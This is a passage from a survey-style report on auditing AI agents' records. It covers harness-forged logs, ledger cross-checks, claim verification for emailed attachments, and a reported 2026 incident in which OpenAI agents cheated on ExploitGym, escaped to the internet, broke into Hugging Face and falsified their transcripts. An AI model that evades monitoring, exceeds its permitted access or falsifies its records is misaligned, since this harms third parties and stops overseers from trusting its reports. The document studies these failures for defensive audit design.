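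The agents in the experiments repair software. Eight of the fourteen tasks recreate failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that changed data anyway. The other six are real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source Python projects. The records came from five harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. Each harness ran every task twice with a given model, for at most seven minutes per run.

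| Set of runs | Model driving the agent | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 |
| Third, added in November 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 |

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records. Besides the harness's record, they received two files that the researchers had produced themselves: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. Each model had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, decide whether the agent had fixed it, and quote supporting passages. In separate sessions, each model judged whether someone had altered a record. Thirty-three volunteers did samples of the same work or checked the scoring.

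### Who wrote the evidence

A program labelled each quoted passage by its author. It labelled the agent's own words "narration" and tool output saved by the harness "corroborated". Anything written outside the harness was also "corroborated", and received the stronger label "witnessed" as well. In one record, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message claimed "All checks pass". A reader had corroboration from quoting the tool's report, but not from quoting the agent's claim.

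The models overrated their evidence. Claude labeled 87% of its citations as corroborated, but the program classified only 69% that way. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Only 16% to 22% of the citations were witnessed, but this figure depends heavily on the design, because only the two added files could qualify. It rose to 29% for Claude on the GPT-5.5 runs, whose records were shorter.

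An earlier benchmark, *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), also tests whether a log contains enough evidence to answer a question about a decision, rather than just whether a log exists. It uses synthetic records and gives each one a single label, whereas Dai and colleagues used real records written by harnesses and labelled each passage separately.

### What sixteen frameworks keep

The researchers also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and the five harnesses from the runs. None kept a record that an outsider could check against something the framework hadn't written itself. Thirteen had nothing that qualified. The other three kept an audit log that partly met the standard, but a reader would have had to trust the software that wrote it.

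On a separate scale for session records, fourteen frameworks either kept no durable record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. Cline, for example, keeps an append-only audit log but changes its session records. Only one framework computed a checksum over its own record, and none had a second writer.

A language model scored each framework in three independent passes and had to quote a file and line for every score. A model from another vendor repeated the audit and also found no framework that met the standard. People rechecked 33 of the scores for other properties and agreed with 26, slightly below the researchers' 80% target. People also judged the 31 scores on which the two models disagreed. Only one of these concerned outside verification. The second model had scored aider as partly meeting the standard, and people decided that it didn't. The audit left out Claude Code because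 its source isn't public, so closed commercial products may keep better records than the frameworks audited.

### False records that pass verification

Dai and colleagues modified aider to test a harness that writes a false record from the start. In 14 runs it never saved the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model hadn't written, which said that the agent had re-run the tests and that "every test passes". A hash chain over aider's own record verified on all 28 runs.

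The false record was bound to pass verification because the software hashed whatever aider wrote. A witness would only have stored the hash of a record that was already false.

When the researchers asked Claude what had happened in the 14 runs with the invented paragraph, it quoted the paragraph every time and correctly labelled it as the agent's own words. When they asked directly whether the record was faithful, it objected to all 14. The paragraph mentioned a test run whose output was nowhere in the record, so a suspicious reader could notice the discrepancy. The records with a missing reply contained less evidence of the change. Claude objected to 7 of those 14 records, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and to even more of the honest ones, 11 of 14.

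SWE-agent's records had gaps even when no one had tampered with them. Some models send several tool calls in one reply, which SWE-agent doesn't accept. It discards the reply, prompts the model to try again, and saves neither the calls nor the rejection. It treats calls with an unknown argument the same way. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records, and the gaps affected 19 of 28 runs. The researchers could explain all but two of the missing calls.

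A rejected call doesn't run, so what's missing from these records is mostly attempts. Attempts can matter in an audit, as with the blocked email in Nian and colleagues' example. Of 365 unaltered records from the three sets of runs, 33 either lacked something the model had produced or attributed the harness's words to the model. SWE-agent wrote 31 of the 33.

### What readers notice

For the main test of readers, a script altered one entry in a copy of each of 115 primary records. It deleted an entry in 46 copies, rewrote one in 28 and added an invented one in 41. The readers saw the altered and clean copies separately. The table also shows how often readers with an unaltered record named the fault the agent had been working on.

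| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| People, by majority | 79% (11 of 14 runs) | 36.5% | 9.6% |

The records clearly help find faults. Claude named the fault in 17% of runs from the final code alone, 64% from the two added files, and 91% from the harness's record. The exact percentages depend on who marks the answers. Three models marked them, and an answer counted if two accepted it. The strictest model alone would have given Claude 72% and Gemini 49%.

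Gemini caught by far the most alterations, but it also flagged 42% of the clean copies. The detection rate alone is a poor measure, because a reader who flagged every record would catch all 115 alterations. Gemini was only about twice as likely to flag an altered copy as a clean one, while Claude was about nine times as likely. But a pass from Gemini was better evidence that a record was clean, since Gemini passed only 15% of the altered copies and Claude passed half.

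False alarms matter even more when tampering is rare. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records, ten of them false. At these rates, Gemini would flag about nine of the ten false records and 413 honest ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Claude would flag about five of the false records and 51 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. An auditor could use either model to help choose which records to examine first, but not to support an accusation.

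*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an extreme example of how detection rates can mislead. A model judged customer-support runs from only the request and the final reply, and flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four types of fault. But those faults hadn't changed the reply, so the model had the same information it would have had in a clean run, and the percentages were its false alarm rates. When Mohammadi had the same model check every step, it caught all the faults of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. This worked because the faults were visible in the steps, whereas a false record may not show the fault at all.

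The readers in *Hearsay* had particular trouble with deletions. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the copies with a missing entry, compared with 20% of the clean copies. A stronger model might catch more inconsistencies, but if a harness leaves out a message and the rest of the record still makes sense, the record may contain no sign of the deletion.

Some details of the test make these rates uncertain. The researchers shortened records by replacing repeated text with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false alarm rate by about ten points. When the script changed a test's verdict, it left in place error messages that a careful forger would have removed. The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew through their universities, so professional auditors might do better.

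### Comparing the record with a second one

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues put recorders at those two points. All traffic between the harness and the model goes through a proxy, a program that copies each message before passing it on. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the harness runs, logs every process the harness starts and every file it changes. Both recorders write to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the ledger's latest hash. Another program copies the harness's own record as it grows, which exposes later edits.

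Software then compares the ledger with the record in both directions. The table shows this comparison for the two kinds of false record that the modified version of aider produced.

| Ledger | Harness's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first reply | Nothing | Omission |
| The model's second reply | The same text | Match |
| Nothing | Paragraph claiming that "every test passes" | Fabrication |

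The first check, called the query, searches the record for each message in the ledger. The second, the reverse check, searches the ledger for each message in the record, which also exposes rewritten messages. Both look for matching text, so nobody has to judge whether a passage seems suspicious. Each record format needs its own rule, 15 to 26 lines of code, for splitting a record into messages.

The ledger is useful only because its entries don't come from the harness. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a collector that instead gets its events from the harness's notifications or transcript. This design keeps the log and the signing key out of the agent's reach. But the collector will sign a false event if the harness reports one, so its log can't serve as an independent check on the harness.

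### How many alterations the checks reported

| Test | False records reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies from the primary runs | 98 of 115 | Not comparable |
| Altered copies from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Altered copies from the GPT-5.5 runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 with cline and opencode, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

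The primary runs are a weak test because the researchers wrote the rules using those same records and let the checks compare each altered copy with its original, which an auditor wouldn't have. Most of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent's records, for which the researchers hadn't yet written a reverse check.

For the DeepSeek runs, the checks had to work from one copy at a time. They flagged 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. The reverse check needs a list of exemptions, because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the proxy. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. After they added more, it flagged one. The low number of false alarms is less impressive because they wrote some of the added exemptions after seeing the records.

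The GPT-5.5 test removed this problem. Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the first run, and the checks still reported 64 of 66 alterations without a false alarm from the reverse check. The researchers also compared the 199 clean records from both tests with the ledgers of unrelated runs to make sure the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything. The reverse check flagged all 199.

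The zero applies only to the reverse check. The query reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 clean records, all from SWE-agent. The calls really were missing, so these weren't false alarms, but nobody had hidden them on purpose. The comparison shows that two accounts differ, but an auditor would still have to find out why.

In the later runs with cline and opencode, the script the researchers had prepared couldn't read opencode's exported database properly and reported only three of its eight omissions. They then decoded the export and found all eight, which is the figure in the table. Anyone using this method would have to maintain a reader for every record format, and a harness update could break any of those readers.

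The extra storage and processing time are modest. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, or 2.78 times in the form the researchers used. The proxy took a median of about one millisecond per call.

Giving the ledger to a reader helped much less than the automatic comparison did. On the primary runs, Claude named the fault in 89% of runs with the ledger and 91% without it, and the other two models also changed by no more than about two points. The models quoted more witnessed passages with the ledger, and Claude's share rose from 21.5% to 33.9%. The researchers never asked readers to look for alterations with the ledger, so they might be able to. But readers would have to match two long logs message by message, which software does faster and more reliably.

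### What the checks can't see

In the GPT-5.5 test, the checks missed two alterations. One of them changed a test result from failed to passed in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the proxy has no copy, and an exemption made the reverse check skip it. The last test result is probably the one a dishonest operator would most want to change. The sandbox can partly compensate by logging the exit code, a number a program returns when it ends to report success or failure, but it doesn't record the output itself.

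The reverse check also skips the user's messages, because neither recorder can confirm who wrote them. If Operator's harness had added a fake message from Fowler approving the egg order, this check would not have detected it.

For 100 further records, the researchers gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. It succeeded only by repeating genuine sentences, and a small fix then prevented this.

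The experiments covered only short coding tasks, in which most of the agent's effects are on the same computer. A sandbox can log a changed file, but it can't confirm that Instacart accepted an order or that a bank made a payment. For those actions, the second record would have to come from Instacart or the bank.

### False results given to the model as well

A dishonest harness can also deceive the model. Dai and colleagues changed mini-SWE-agent so that whenever the task's test failed, the harness replaced the output with a passing result before it reached the model or the record. The harness sent this false result to the model through the proxy, so the ledger contained it too, and comparing messages could no longer expose it.

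But the sandbox had logged the real exit code. The false result appeared in 11 of the 14 modified runs, and checking the exit codes caught all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. In two of the modified runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude correctly reported this from the harness's record alone, but reported both faults as fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to generalise from, but they show how an outside log can mislead a reader who doesn't know which parts of it only repeat the harness.

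Exit codes work here because a test program signals failure separately from its printed output. Many tools have no equivalent. If a harness changed the price on a shop's page before the model read it, the browser would normally exit just as it would if the price were genuine. An auditor would need a copy of the page from the shop.

### When the operator keeps the ledger

The researchers assumed that a harness couldn't write to the ledger or bypass the proxy, but nothing prevented it from doing either in the primary runs. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they gave each recorder its own database permissions and blocked every network route except the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

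The experiments also assumed that the operator was honest. The operator runs both recorders and owns the database, so it can remove the protections and rewrite the ledger to match a false record. A timestamp would expose this only if the auditor also had the original hash, and it wouldn't help if the operator had controlled the recorders from the beginning.

The model provider may have an independent copy of its traffic with the agent. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The two checks gave the same results when run on these copies instead of the ledger's. For the later runs, the provider returned only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316, but all the returned calls matched.

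An auditor can't count on getting these copies. The researchers fetched theirs within 24 hours, using the ID of each call. An auditor might arrive months later and have to get the IDs from the operator. The provider also has no record of processes or exit codes, so its copies wouldn't expose a harness that had given the model false results. If the operator runs the model on its own computers, there is no outside provider. The egg order would have had a similar problem, because OpenAI both supplied the model and ran the agent.

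## From records to a verdict: one claim about an agent's emails

An auditor with records from several writers still has to decide what those records show about a promise the operator has made. Zhao works through an example in which a firm's agent summarises the documents in a case folder and can email them to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao made up the records for teaching and didn't run an agent, so the example explains a method but doesn't measure how well it works.

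### Five questions about each action

The method extends a framework by Nian and colleagues, in which an audit of a single action has to answer five questions. Each answer depends on a different property of the records, which they call a dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | Question | How the record of an email can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent sent an email but not to whom |
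| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for an approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email but not the one that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The operator can edit it without leaving a trace |

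If none of the relevant records contains a field that a policy depends on, an auditor can't decide whether any action complied with the policy, however many events the log holds. For example, if a policy requires a person to approve each recipient and the log format has no field for recipients, compliance is undecidable for every email. Nian and colleagues concede that this "is not a deep result", but it means that a designer who leaves out one field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check, and later analysis can't recover the missing values.

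Their definition is slightly too strict, though. Suppose a policy requires both an approval and a virus scan. Complete approval records show that nobody approved a certain email, but its scan result is missing. The email broke the policy whatever the scan found, yet under their definition the claim would be undecidable. Zhao's later rule avoids this problem because one proven violation settles a claim even if other records are missing.

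### Making the claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: a policy, a scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The firm's sentence about external emails doesn't meet this standard, so Zhao rewrites it:

| Element | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
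| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorisation server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway that every external email must pass |
| Decision rule | One of the three verdicts below |

The verdicts are:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one email in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
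- Supported: the records show that they cover every email in scope, and every one complied.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither of these. The auditor must then name the missing record.

Agreeing on the rule before anyone opens the logs prevents either side from picking a standard that suits the evidence. Zhao borrows this from professional assurance work, in which an accountant must ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting an engagement. But Zhao leaves out materiality, or how large an error has to be to matter, so one unapproved email in ten thousand produces the same verdict as five thousand would.

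The rewritten claim is also much narrower. It covers only emails with attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without affecting the verdict. It lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A customer who had read only the firm's original claim would probably not expect either exception, so an auditor should publish the rewritten claim alongside the verdict.

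### Why a click in the agent's window isn't enough

P-7 requires a grant from the authorisation server because the agent's own record of an approval is weak evidence. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes how grants should work in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS relies on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. The user signs in to the authorisation server, sees what access the agent is requesting, and approves it. The server then issues a token that the agent presents to the mail service. The server can therefore keep an approval record that the agent can't write.

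If the user instead clicks "approve" in the agent's chat window, the agent's software displays the question, receives the answer and writes the log entry. A bug or a malicious instruction could make the software display one recipient and email another, or record a click that never happened. AIMS therefore forbids agents to treat such a click as sufficient authorisation. The agent should turn the click into a request to the authorisation server, which can ask the user to approve the action separately, for example through an app on their phone. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the protocol they suggest for this doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task. An agent that sends emails would often need confirmation at that point.

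A valid grant doesn't always mean a person approved anything, because AIMS also lets an agent obtain a token on its own behalf. P-7 excludes such tokens. AIMS doesn't require a grant to name a recipient or a file, and it leaves the policy and the test for compliance to each organisation. Two firms could follow AIMS even if one had a person approve every attachment and the other had a user give the agent permanent permission to email anyone.

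### Three logs side by side

Zhao takes the March claim through five states of evidence:

| Evidence | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Configuration only | Not yet examined | Not yet examined | Not yet examined | March claim undecidable |
| B. Email tx-19 | Names grant g-5531, the recipient and the attachment's hash | The user Alvarez approved g-5531 for that recipient and hash at 10:02:11 | Delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | This email complied |
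| C. Email tx-23 | A click by Alvarez in the chat window, but no grant | Complete, with no grant that covers this email | Delivery to an outside press address, with a matching hash | This email broke P-7; March claim contradicted |
| D. Email tx-31 | No grant, and no ID linking the entry to other logs | Lost for that hour | No record of approvals | This email undecidable |
| E. A fourth email | No entry, though the log verifies | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | This email undecidable |

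The configuration (A) included an approval step and let the agent email any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. An auditor could reasonably criticise the broad permission, but the configuration doesn't show what the agent sent in March.

Three separately written records match, which shows that the first email, tx-19, complied. The agent's log only names a grant, so the auditor has to find that grant in the server's log and check that it was valid when the agent sent the email. The gateway computed the attachment's hash itself, which rules out a different file under the same name. The auditor would still have to check every other delivery in March.

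The email to the press address, tx-23, contradicts the March claim. Alvarez may have clicked "approve", in which case the firm's original sentence would be true of this email even though the email broke P-7. The auditor should therefore report that the email lacked the required grant, not that nobody approved it. The finding depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a valid grant. That period may begin before March, since one grant can cover later emails.

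For tx-31, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. The missing grant may have been in that hour, so Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure and doesn't count the email as a violation. This is fair to an honest operator, but it gives a dishonest one a reason to lose logs, because an undecidable finding looks better than a contradiction. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is incomplete. A customer could settle this in advance with a contract that counts a lost log as a breach.

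The fourth email (E) is in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, which is signed and hash-chained and passes verification. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so the firm could have rewritten the chain. The agent may also have sent the email by a route its log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. Or an employee may have sent it from the mail account that people share with the agent. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sends each email. Giving the agent its own account that no employee could sign in to would also help.

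None of the five states supports the March claim. Suppose the gateway's log showed 212 external emails with attachments from the agent in March (an invented figure). To support the claim, the auditor would have to match all 212 to valid grants and establish that the log omitted no other such emails.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that the agent's log can never support the claim by itself, however well cryptography protects it. The proof compares two possible histories:

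| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with a valid grant | a, b | a, b |
| Emails in the agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Does the claim hold? | Yes | No |

The argument has four steps:

1. In the second history, the agent sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log is then the same in both histories.
2. A decision rule that reads only this log receives the same input both times, so it must return the same verdict both times.
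3. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
4. A sound rule, one that never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one, must therefore return "undecidable".

Signatures, a hash chain or an outside checkpoint wouldn't help, because the software computes all of them from the entries, and the entries are identical. The same reasoning applies to any records that a violation could leave unchanged. For example, if the agent could send email through a second gateway that kept no log, the first gateway's log couldn't support the claim either.

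The proof also covers approvals. If only the agent's software records them, it could have written any approval entry without anyone having approved the email. The auditor therefore needs a record from an independent writer that includes every detail the policy requires the person to approve. If the server recorded that Alvarez had approved an email but left out the recipient, the auditor couldn't tell whether Alvarez had approved sending it to the press.

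Despite these results, the agent's log is useful even for a claim it can't support alone. For tx-19, the auditor learned from the log which grant to look for.

### Why one exception is enough

A claim about every email is false if one email breaks the policy. If the gateway's records show that the agent sent tx-23, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, then every history that fits those records includes the violation, and showing that other emails were properly approved would not change the verdict.

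Supporting a claim is harder than refuting it because the auditor has to rule out violations that nobody has found. An outsider with limited access can therefore sometimes refute an operator's claim but can rarely confirm it. If an operator opens three of a thousand records, those three may reveal a violation, but three clean records provide almost no evidence about the other 997.

Refuting the March claim still takes more than one record, because the violation is the absence of a grant, which the auditor can establish only with a complete log. A ban on emailing a certain competitor would be easier to test, since one authenticated delivery to that competitor would disprove compliance. Fowler's egg order was more like the March claim, because the card company's alert showed that Operator had made a purchase but not that it had failed to ask first. OpenAI's admission established that it hadn't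 asked.

### Who counts as an independent writer

The model behind these proofs assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. Zhao defines the audited party as the agent and the team that runs it, and treats the authorisation server and mail gateway as independent because other teams run them. This works for an internal audit. But for a customer who distrusts the whole firm, all three logs come from the firm, so the proof applies to them together. If the firm could remove an email from the gateway's log, the three logs couldn't support the claim.

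A separate company that handles the firm's email would be a better source. The recipients' mail servers wouldn't be enough, because each has only the emails sent to it, and an auditor wouldn't know which recipients to ask about. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reaches a similar result with a different model. In its worst case, an internal audit that relies on the provider's logs and on the same family of AI model as the agent finds nothing.

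Independent writers also make mistakes. Jing's ledger lost about one record in ten with just two processes writing to it, and a similar fault in the authorisation server could make an approved email look like a violation. Alvarez's approval of tx-19 is recorded three seconds before the agent sent it, but if the server's clock was running four seconds slow, the approval came after the email. Zhao recommends checking the grant at the gateway before delivery, which would remove the doubt about timing and stop emails that have no grant.

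Another assumption of the model is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. This could be false if someone stole Alvarez's password. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sign-in methods that resist this kind of theft, such as passkeys, but those don't help if Alvarez leaves a computer unlocked.

In this model, the audited party can omit actions and record approvals that never happened, but it never records an action it didn't take. This is reasonable for a firm defending itself, which has little reason to invent a violation, but an individual employee might have a reason to. The gateway shows only that tx-23 came from a shared account, so only the agent's own log attributes the email to the agent. An employee who had leaked the document could have added that log entry to shift the blame, and the auditor would then wrongly find that the agent had broken P-7.

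*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. Brandes's own automatic checks on decision records accept a false record if its form is correct. The comparison that Dai and colleagues tested checks for invented entries as well as missing ones, but it wouldn't help here because the email was sent and only the sender is in doubt.

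Finally, every email has to pass through the gateway. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording the actions of groups of agents, would place recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and delegation. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel, so a missing event leaves a gap in the numbering. But the design assumes, but cannot verify, that no action takes place on a channel without a recorder. An agent with a web browser could upload the same document to a file-sharing site. The mail gateway wouldn't record that upload, and the March claim wouldn't cover it.

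Zhao hasn't tested the method. Testing it would mean planting known violations in complete records, removing some of the evidence, and counting how often auditors reached the right verdict. It would also mean timing each check, because matching every email to a grant could be slow when the logs share no ID.

### Privacy, delegation and the meaning of an email

Zhao leaves privacy out of the analysis, although a second writer creates another copy of potentially sensitive data. Even without the text of the emails, the gateway's log shows whom the firm is writing to, which a law firm's clients may want to keep secret. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. For P-7, those fields would include the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash. But later investigators may need other fields to answer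 questions that nobody anticipated when the firm chose what to keep.

The method doesn't cover chains of delegating agents either. If the document agent passed a file to a second agent and that agent emailed it, the March claim wouldn't count the email, because it covers only emails the first agent sent. An operator could meet the claim by having another agent send the risky emails. Widening the scope to every agent that receives work from the first would include those emails, but the auditor would then need the records of each hand-off, possibly from several companies.

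Nian and colleagues tested a partial substitute for missing hand-off records. Each agent's model embeds a hidden statistical signal in the text it writes, so an auditor with the right keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of a shared document. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. The signal also can't show who gave an agent its task or whether a person approved it.

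The method also doesn't cover policies that depend on what an email means. P-7 is easy to check because software can compare recipients and hashes. A rule against revealing information that could identify a customer is much harder to check, because someone has to read each attachment, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a job title and a town identify a person. A firm could replace that rule with one that requires a lawyer to approve every attachment. An auditor could then tell from the records whether a lawyer had approved each one, but not whether the lawyer had read it.

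## The Hugging Face incident: outside investigators reading OpenAI's transcripts

Zhao made up the logs for the March claim. In July 2026, a real incident left records of agents' actions at two companies, and outside investigators were able to read some of one company's records.

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July they exchanged messages through Artifactory, the internal server that supplied their software packages, and used it to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to have access to. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without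 knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and made this public the next day.

Neither company had the whole record:

| Holder | Records | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning; the messages they left on Artifactory | OpenAI and its advisers; three outside investigators, in part |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own servers; some of the agents' logs from a machine they had taken over | Hugging Face and its forensic specialists |
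| Other companies | Traces in accounts and machines that the agents used on the way | Those companies; OpenAI, for files it preserved from one account |

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

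Later in July the company published a fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face took these actions from the agents' logs on a rented machine at Modal, a cloud company, then compared them with logs from its own servers. The agents had taken over the machine from one of Modal's customers and used it as a base.

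The comparison was necessary because the agents had full control of the rented machine and could have altered its logs. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they may have been able to alter some of the company's own logs too.

The figure of 17,600 is the number of actions Hugging Face could recover, and the agents probably took more. The company retrieved only some of the logs from the rented machine, and it deciphered most but not all of the content that the agents had encrypted. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

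| 9 July | 10 July | 11 July | 12 July | 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

The agents didn't get into Hugging Face's servers until 11 July, but more than a quarter of the actions took place in the two days before. Hugging Face's servers could have logged little of that activity, so this part of the timeline probably depends mainly on the logs from the rented machine.

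### Six days at OpenAI

Three outside investigators read OpenAI's records: two from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in detail. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August, making six days in all. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

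The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models they ran on, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, although the investigators read almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI said that an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which went on until at least 19 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident.

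The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and worked mainly from two sets of records.

One was a copy of the Artifactory storage area that had served as the main message board. Of its roughly 20 million entries, 1.2 million began with a prefix that the agents used to mark their messages. These entries, many of them fragments of larger files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. An OpenAI researcher helped METR examine the remaining entries, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

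The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can show how the attack worked but not how common it was. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board and found 1,196, some of which it had already supplied. METR estimated from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so METR's percentages apply only to those that used the board, not to all agents in the evaluation.

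METR then tested whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. The results suggested that the agents in the transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. But many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset and wiped recent activity. METR therefore estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board.

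Using one record to find gaps in another was sensible, but it could not have revealed a missing agent that read the board without posting, or one that communicated somewhere else. Both records also came from OpenAI.

### Using one of the suspects as a reader

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading and pick out passages for them to check. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some searches covered all the transcripts, and others only 10 to 30.

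The agents made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The summary METR received didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

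GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had lied. Repeating a sample of the searches with another developer's model would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor. Running a downloadable model, like the one Hugging Face used, on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem.

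### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents had falsified tool-call records, so the recorded command or its result wasn't genuine. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search that found these cases missed others METR already knew about. All the falsified records METR found were small, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler examples and found none, but a successful forgery would have been harder to detect.

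The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as instructed, and they wanted to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check. At least 20% of the agents in the set showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts.

Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in controlled tests, whereas here the agents under investigation had corrupted a record that their operator was presumably trying to keep accurately. A hash chain over these records would have verified here too, despite the false entries. A second recorder could have exposed those entries, but only if it ran outside the virtual machine that contained the agent's workspace, since some agents had also gained control of that machine.

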